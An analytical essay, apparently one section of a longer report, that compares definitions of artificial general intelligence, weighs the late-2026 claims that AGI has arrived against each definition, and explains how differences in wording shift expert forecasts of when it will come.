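If these projects succeeded, their agents would come closest to meeting the definitions of AGI based on learning. An agent that could enter an unfamiliar workplace and learn the job would fit Shanahan's description. ARC Prize's definition also requires it to learn as efficiently as a person. An agent that needed a million simulated careers to become an excellent nurse would fail that requirement.

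Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would be harder to meet. Continual learning could raise GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, but the agent would still need the other nine abilities. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels require one system to perform well on most cognitive tasks. Sutton and Javed expect a single design to produce many minds, each with its own experience and skills. One copy might learn law and another chemistry, and neither would necessarily reach DeepMind's "Competent AGI" level.

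OpenAI's 2018 definition might count those copies together, because it refers to "systems" in the plural. To meet it, the copies would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work with little supervision, including work whose results are slow to appear or hard to measure.

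## Whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI take people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argued in February 2026 that people are a bad example because evolution fitted them to a small range of tasks and left them poor at many others. They conclude that "human-level" cannot define "general", and they would replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

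### Chess and Moravec's paradox

The argument starts with natural selection, which favoured the skills people needed to survive. Those skills feel easy even when they are extremely complicated. This is one explanation for Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers have done calculus for decades, but in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun says robots still can't do what any cat can.

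The paradox is good evidence that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. It is much weaker evidence that people can do only a narrow range of tasks, because people evolved to walk but can also learn calculus.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example of a task people do badly. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better. LeCun says people play badly because they have too little memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

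Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people perform, whereas generality is about how many different tasks they can learn. People can learn chess even though evolution can't have prepared them for it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range excludes chess and calculus, people also adapt outside it. If it includes them because they draw on evolved abilities such as planning, it includes anything people can learn, and no discovery about people could disprove the claim.

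LeCun gave a more mathematical version of the argument in a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes to some patterns and no to the rest. Two fibres can form four patterns, which allows 2⁴ = 16 different tasks. Three fibres allow 256. A million fibres allow 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks, and a brain could perform only a vanishingly small share of them.

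But the same is true of any physical machine. A machine that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰ of them) could have only 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ settings, while 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030. If being general means covering a noticeable share of all possible tasks, nothing can be general, so the argument gives no reason to think people are narrower than any other system.

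### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as meaning that no single learning method works best for every problem. David Wolpert published the first version in 1996. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average. For methods that learn from examples, this means equally well on cases they have not yet seen.

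To see why, suppose a forecaster predicts rain from whether it is cloudy and whether it is windy. There are four kinds of day and 16 possible rules for which of them bring rain. The forecaster has seen three kinds of day and must predict the fourth. Two of the 16 rules fit those three days. The fourth is rainy under one and dry under the other, so either forecast is right under only one of them. This holds whatever the first three days were like, so every method averages 50% across all 16 rules, including one that always bets against the obvious pattern.

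Past success doesn't help either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes imaginary creatures that each follow a fixed rule for answering any number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. They face one number a day, and only those that answer with the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new number on day four, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that can handle new numbers only if simple rules, such as "give the same number back", were more common to begin with.

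The real world doesn't contain every possible problem in equal numbers, and Wolpert describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for search problems, such as finding the lowest point in a landscape. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values in any problem always produces another problem in the set. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 sets that can be formed from the 16 rules pass this test. Real landscapes fail it because neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would put cliffs between many of them.

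In another thought experiment about shuffling, a surgeon scrambles the fibres of a baby's optic nerve. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the scene. This wiring is a real specialisation, but it suits almost every scene anyone will ever look at, so it rules out very little that matters to people.

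Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found evidence that very different real problems share structure. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks as images, then trained vision networks on the images. The networks learned rules that held for new data, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random settings favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle a wide range of problems.

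Wolpert would object that showing the world is not uniform isn't enough to justify a particular method. A preference for simplicity is still an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every learner has to start with some assumption, but they think the one behind Solomonoff induction is much better than the rest. Like Hutter's AIXI, Solomonoff induction favours the shorter programs among those that could have produced the data. It predicts as well as any method a computer could run, up to a fixed penalty, which can be large when the other method is specialised and uses relevant background knowledge. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but it shows that a learner can be very general without contradicting the theorem.

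The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but hardly any definition of AGI requires one. Even the universal intelligence measure, which covers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight.

### Are specialists always better?

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse at each job than a specialist.

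This assumes that training on one task helps little with the others. Suppose learning to translate from any one of ten languages takes 100 hours of training, but 60 of those hours teach things that all ten have in common. Ten specialists would need 1,000 hours in total, while one generalist would need 60 + 10 × 40 = 460. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but note that tasks can also interfere with each other when one system learns them together.

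Specialised and general systems have both succeeded in practice. AlphaFold, a specialist, transformed the prediction of protein shapes. But Goldblum and colleagues point out that the transformer, a general type of neural network, now does many jobs that once needed programs designed for a single task. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts inside itself. Given that exception, it is hard to see what result would count against their claim.

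### General or universal?

The public dispute began in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Hassabis considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can. The Decoder quotes him as conceding that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, but his point was about what a brain could learn in principle.

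This is partly true. A person with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and play as well as the program. If the program took a billion steps to choose a move and the person did one step per second, each move would take the person about 32 years.

Following a program, however, is different from learning one. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent just because someone could install the right software.

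Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if they are, people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are missing. LeCun gives the example of a hot gas, whose molecules might be moving in an intricate pattern even though people notice only properties like temperature and pressure.

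The reply is effective against Hassabis's claim about unlimited resources, since no one has them. But it again relies on counting all possible problems, a standard that no machine could meet either. The heat example also understates people's ability to learn about things they can't perceive. Physicists worked out that gases consist of molecules, even though nobody can see a molecule unaided.

Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about what people have learned with finite resources, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that human intelligence has a narrow range.

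### One ability or many

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, also denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", but for a different reason. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict. Because young children's minds are changing so fast, they learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

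If she is right, no single ingredient makes a mind good at everything, but most definitions of AGI don't require one. A system with one part that learns quickly and another that plans carefully could still do a wide range of tasks. Trade-offs would make such a system harder to build or more expensive to run.

People already get around many of these trade-offs by working together. No one could design and build a 747 alone, but a company can employ some people who are good at wing design and others who are good at contracts. Writing lets people use what others learned centuries ago. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which would have been impossible for anyone a few hundred years ago. People have since accumulated more knowledge and changed what they teach, and he doesn't think children have necessarily become more intelligent.

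Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They separate the claim that an educated adult can do many things from the claim that humanity is general because its members can specialise in anything. They reject the second claim because even the best specialists, like Carlsen, have low limits. But tools raise those limits, and a person with a laptop can play better chess than Carlsen by using programs that people wrote.

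The reply shows that people with tools, books and colleagues can do a very wide range of tasks, but a single person without them can do far fewer. Anyone who uses civilisation as evidence that humans are general should therefore compare an AI system with a civilisation, or at least allow the AI the same libraries and colleagues when comparing it with one person.

### Three tests for a definition

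Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI into eight types, using two criteria. The first is whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's 2018 definition, for example, requires a system to do important things that people can do.

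They then test whether each definition is feasible, consistent and assessable. A feasible definition describes a system that someone could in theory build, a consistent one calls a system general only if it really is, and an assessable one gives a clear way to measure progress. They find that none of the definitions they examine passes all three tests.

| Definition | Test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
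| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Hassabis: does almost any cognitive task people can | Consistent | Covers only human tasks, and not physical ones |
| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | Consistent | Chollet admits that people are general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: does a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Feasible | Needs too many resources |
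| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in any computable environment | Feasible | Needs too many resources |
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Assessable | The list of tasks keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues' verdict on Morris and colleagues is doubtful, because Morris and colleagues' levels are demanding but don't require infinite resources. Goldfeder and colleagues also judge OpenAI's definition twice, because it appears in Morris and colleagues' paper too. When they judge it as part of that paper, they fail it as inconsistent because it covers only economically valuable work.

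Together, the tests rule out almost any definition of general intelligence, because one that covers every task is infeasible and one that covers fewer is inconsistent. That follows from reading "general" as "universal", which is not how people normally use the word. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every conceivable illness. *The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar result, that a universal problem solver is impossible if the range of problems is unlimited, and that a solver for a limited range is general only relative to that range. A definition of general intelligence should therefore state the range of tasks it covers.

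Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this dispute is only about a word. They answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who think humans are fully general may aim only to copy them. That is a reasonable worry about the research agenda, but it doesn't make a definition with a clearly stated range incoherent.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Their substitute is a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. They suggest building such a system with world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data.

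Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is in some ways a more ambitious target than AGI. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at "most" valuable work, while Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has to be able to surpass them at everything they do. Taken literally, that is impossible, because most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly and nothing can beat perfect play. The paper's abstract has a weaker version, "anything important that we can do", which avoids the problem but makes the definition depend on what counts as important.

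Requiring a system to be able to learn tasks, rather than already know how to do them, makes the goal more feasible because the system needn't store every skill at once. But a system that can learn any human task is a very general learner, so if the No Free Lunch theorem counted against AGI, it would count against this goal too. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that they care only about human tasks and other useful ones, but supporters of AGI can say the same.

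The goal easily passes the consistency test because it makes no claim to be general. It is less clear whether the goal describes one system or many. Goldfeder and colleagues want one AI for proteins and another for laundry, and they reject a single best architecture. If engineers have to build a new specialized system for each job, then the engineers supply much of the adaptability.

For tasks outside the human range, somebody also has to decide what is useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards but leave the choice to others, calling it largely separate from their argument. Yet that choice determines what the system has to learn. A drug company might give little weight to a disease that affects 200 people, even though those people would put it first. Choosing economic value would also bring back the problems that OpenAI's definition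 has with prices and unpaid work.

Speed is easier to measure than usefulness, but the definition sets no minimum speed. Suppose one system takes a day to learn each of ten tasks, while another takes an hour to learn each of nine and 100 days to learn the tenth. The second is 24 times faster on the typical task but about ten times slower on average, so the ranking depends on which measure is used. It also depends on which time is counted. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looks like superhuman adaptation only if its training time is excluded.

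## Whether AGI already exists: the claims tested against the definitions

Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago and others think it is still far off, yet they often agree about what current systems can do. In 2023 Microsoft researchers announced that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that people disputed whether the abilities they described amounted to general intelligence, but hardly anyone disputed the abilities themselves. Bolder claims have followed, only some of which define AGI.

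### The claim that generality is enough

Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, handle images and sound, and work in dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms", define it as opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for examples, such as "give" and "take".

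Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat this last ability as the dividing line. A translation program can do only what its designers planned, while a language model can attempt anything a user can describe. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many different tasks. They likewise regard invented citations and arithmetic mistakes as flaws in a general system, not as evidence against its generality.

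The dividing line is real, but their definition requires very little performance. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which would include models that could barely write a paragraph. AGI has arrived by this definition, but an employer can't tell from that whether a model can do a job. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements, going back to the 1960s, when Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in one summer.

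### The comment in Nature

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, using a more demanding standard. They require both breadth, which is ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which is strong performance in each. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for the university.

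They begin with what general intelligence doesn't require. Nobody is perfect or has mastered every field, so a machine needn't be or do either. Nor must it work like a human brain or surpass people. Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
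- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best models have reached the first two tiers. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too, because few people ever reach the third tier.

They answer most objections by pointing to people with the same limitation. They reply that people have false memories when critics object that models make things up, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech when critics object that models have no bodies. Critics also call the models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training data and so must fail on new problems. The theorems that AI systems proved later in 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction.

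The same reply can even be made about memory. A model that can't remember yesterday resembles a person with severe amnesia, who may still be highly intelligent. So Chen and colleagues have a good case that the models are intelligent in a general way. But someone with severe amnesia couldn't do most jobs, and most definitions of AGI require more than intelligence in this everyday sense. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI, as if the two were the same.

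Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that their claim depends on functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do. This objection matters if the question is whether a model thinks, but much less for definitions like that of Morris and colleagues, which are based on performance and don't depend on whether a model has a mind.

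Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar answers can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly. In one of the authors' studies, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

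Agüera y Arcas and Norvig respond to objections about process by arguing that if a system passes a good test, how it works shouldn't count against it, and if the test missed something important, people should improve the test. The news study fits this advice well, because a tester could add cases where the right response is to admit uncertainty.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems. They argued that some of the problems had remained unsolved only because they were obscure, and that the models quickly search and recombine existing techniques. The first explanation can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the second might.

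### "AGI has arrived"

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, unlike in an earlier agreement with Microsoft (quoted in Siegler). Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and irrelevant term, according to Information Age.

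Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already made the claim in March, as reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026). According to TechSpot (2026), his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang's claim could still be true, but nobody can check it because he gave no definition. The AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but even if he was, the phrase doesn't specify which humans or what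 they would have to be worse at.

The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI. Astra did extremely well on some benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored much lower on others, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Many of the proposed tests had no direct result for Astra. For the Turing test, for example, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

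It also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified the proof. A claim that one model is AGI therefore needs evidence about that model, although a definition that refers to "systems" in the plural could count both models.

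Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation is a poor explanation for its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, because the software that raised that score preserved the model's reasoning without giving it instructions for playing.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He said this in September, before the large releases of AI proofs that autumn, which contain many things he presumably couldn't have done. It is harder to say whether the proofs show creativity, since a person supplied the central combination of ideas in the Riemann proof. But if AGI required enough creativity to satisfy Goertzel, many people might not meet the requirement.

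Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that the models need too much. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less text. Chen and colleagues disagree because they see efficiency as something general intelligence may lead to, not as part of its definition. Bach's objection is decisive if AGI means learning efficiently, as it does for Chollet, but irrelevant under a definition based only on what a system can do.

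Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared models from before Astra, such as Claude Opus 4.6, with four prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that they met none. It listed tasks that AI still did worse than almost everyone, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and learning from more experience than fits in its context.

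Parts of that list are already out of date. The best models can now finish week-long software tasks, though these have clear goals and few outside obstacles. Todd's example was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which involves missed appointments, changes of mind and arguments about the bill. Models are also still weak at long-term learning.

Todd also argues that calling today's models AGI would lead people to underestimate how much AGI could change the world. This is a reason to use the word carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether a model meets a particular definition.

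### The ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a bet about ten tasks, none of them physical:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
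5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring is allowed, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

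The evidence is strongest for the proofs, because AI systems have produced enormous computer-checked ones, but the agreed test requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different fields. ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for video games, though its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The judges might also accept one of 2026's mathematical results as a Nobel-calibre discovery, if they decide that mathematics counts and that people contributed little. Nobody can be confident about the Pulitzer and the Oscar, and if AI fails both, it must succeed at all eight other tasks.

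Most people could do the first four tasks but few of the rest. Almost any human would therefore fail this test, so failing it is weak evidence against human-level generality. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, which is reasonable.

### Moving the goalposts

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus's reply to Huang, which complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and then cited the ten tasks. Marcus had also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Some of the ten tasks demand more than that, but Marcus published them almost a year before that definition and almost two years before Astra, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

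The broader charge has some historical support. Musser writes that the field used to respond to each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, by redefining what separates people from machines.

Sceptics reply that the early tests were poor proxies, and they have a good argument. Suppose someone expects 90% of general systems to pass a test but only 5% of narrow ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 18 (0.9/0.05). If narrow programs start passing and the second estimate rises to 60%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play superb chess by searching through moves, so it was sensible to give chess less weight as a test.

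Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argue that AGI has arrived, grant that a person who passes a law exam probably has many related skills, whereas developers may have tuned a model to that kind of exam. The Turing test has a similar weakness. In a 2025 study, judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, probably because they were responding to style.

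Anyone can use this reply after any result, which weakens it. Aguilera Briones sensibly suggests that changes to a definition should apply only to future results. ARC Prize followed this rule when it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but he didn't fix a list of those things in advance, and without one a critic can always look for another failure.

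Goalposts can move closer too. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era without applying the test in the company's own charter.

### The verdict for each definition

Aguilera Briones's framework, published in June 2026, offers a way to judge such claims. It asks five questions about a definition:

- Can competent people agree on whether a system passes?
- Does the definition require breadth across areas that nobody can change after seeing the results?
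- Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify the people or standard for comparison?
- Does its meaning stay the same over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict and who certifies it.

Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance at a chosen set of tasks supported the claim, and these scored low on breadth, autonomy and the standard for comparison. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological testing or learning did not support it. The economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts need updating.

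| Definition | Verdict in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Models attempt almost any task a user can describe |
| Breadth and depth comparable to one person's (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably met | Expert results in many fields, but poor long-term memory |
| Success across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict possible | No pass mark, and nobody can compute the score |
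| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Untested | The games cover few skills |
| Median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | No agreed set of tasks |
| A well-educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories |
| Profile of ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | No results for real systems, and no pass mark |
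| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI, 2018) | Not met | Low success on whole projects, and little evidence on physical work |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI, 2026) | No verdict possible | No test or standard for comparison |

GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones would probably score well above its 57%. But a score of 100% requires full marks for memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept notes as a substitute, so current models are very unlikely to reach it.

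The newer evidence is enough to change the verdict on the economic definition from unclear to "not met". Even the best models tested on real freelance projects failed most of them, and none of the models Epoch AI tried in November met its standard for employees. Models score much higher on GDPval, but success at self-contained tasks is not enough for a definition that requires "highly autonomous" systems. The definition also covers the work of nurses, builders and cooks unless one excludes physical work.

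Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" is the hardest definition to judge. If the testers chose tasks that take a skilled person an hour, such as translating a letter or fixing a bug, a current model might well match the median professional on most of them. It would probably do much worse on tasks that last a month and depend on remembering what happened in the first week. Putting a model and some new hires in the same unfamiliar job for several months would be a good test of the ability to learn, which ARC Prize's definition also requires.

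## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Forecasts of AGI vary by decades. Some of the variation comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but a lot of it comes from forecasters using similar names for different events. In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast was that machines would probably outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116.

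### Every task or every occupation

Those dates come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI journals or conferences the year before the survey.

One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, which 774 answered, was about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

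Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

The two forecasts seem inconsistent. An accountant's job consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do the job too. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, or shortly after it. But the forecasts were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

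Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that might be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem further away.
- Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
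- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, makes the last mistake by describing full automation as requiring economic deployment, even though the survey question explicitly excluded deployment.

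Forecasts also changed with the wording of the question, even when the event stayed the same. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. Others estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they didn't know which was more accurate.

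### What later surveys changed

Asking the same question repeatedly over time gives the best evidence of changing opinion. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The equivalent date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

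Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable because "HLMI" has had several meanings. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined it as machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person, and found a median date of 2040–2050 for a 50% chance of reaching it. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines, taken together, to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Differences between the surveys' dates therefore reflect changes in definition as well as changes in opinion.

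In April 2026, the RAND report still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The Forecasting Research Institute had published newer evidence in November 2025, in the first results from its continuing panel of experts. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast can't be converted into a date for HLMI because it is about AI's effects on society, and a technology can transform society, as electricity did, without outperforming people at their work.

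Mathematics is one of the few areas where both sets of forecasts can be checked. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. On the 2025 panel, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. In 2026, AI systems produced solutions to two Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, the latter with substantial human guidance.

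The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house about ten years before it solved such a mathematical problem. If the mathematics came first, they were wrong about the order as well as the speed. The order matters for HLMI because its definition requires AI to be able to do every task, so HLMI arrives only when AI can do the last of them. Even a major advance in mathematics need not bring HLMI closer if wiring houses takes longer.

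### What current forecasts are about

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid vague definitions by publishing the exact conditions that would settle each question. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
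- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A harder question, on general AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions, average 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

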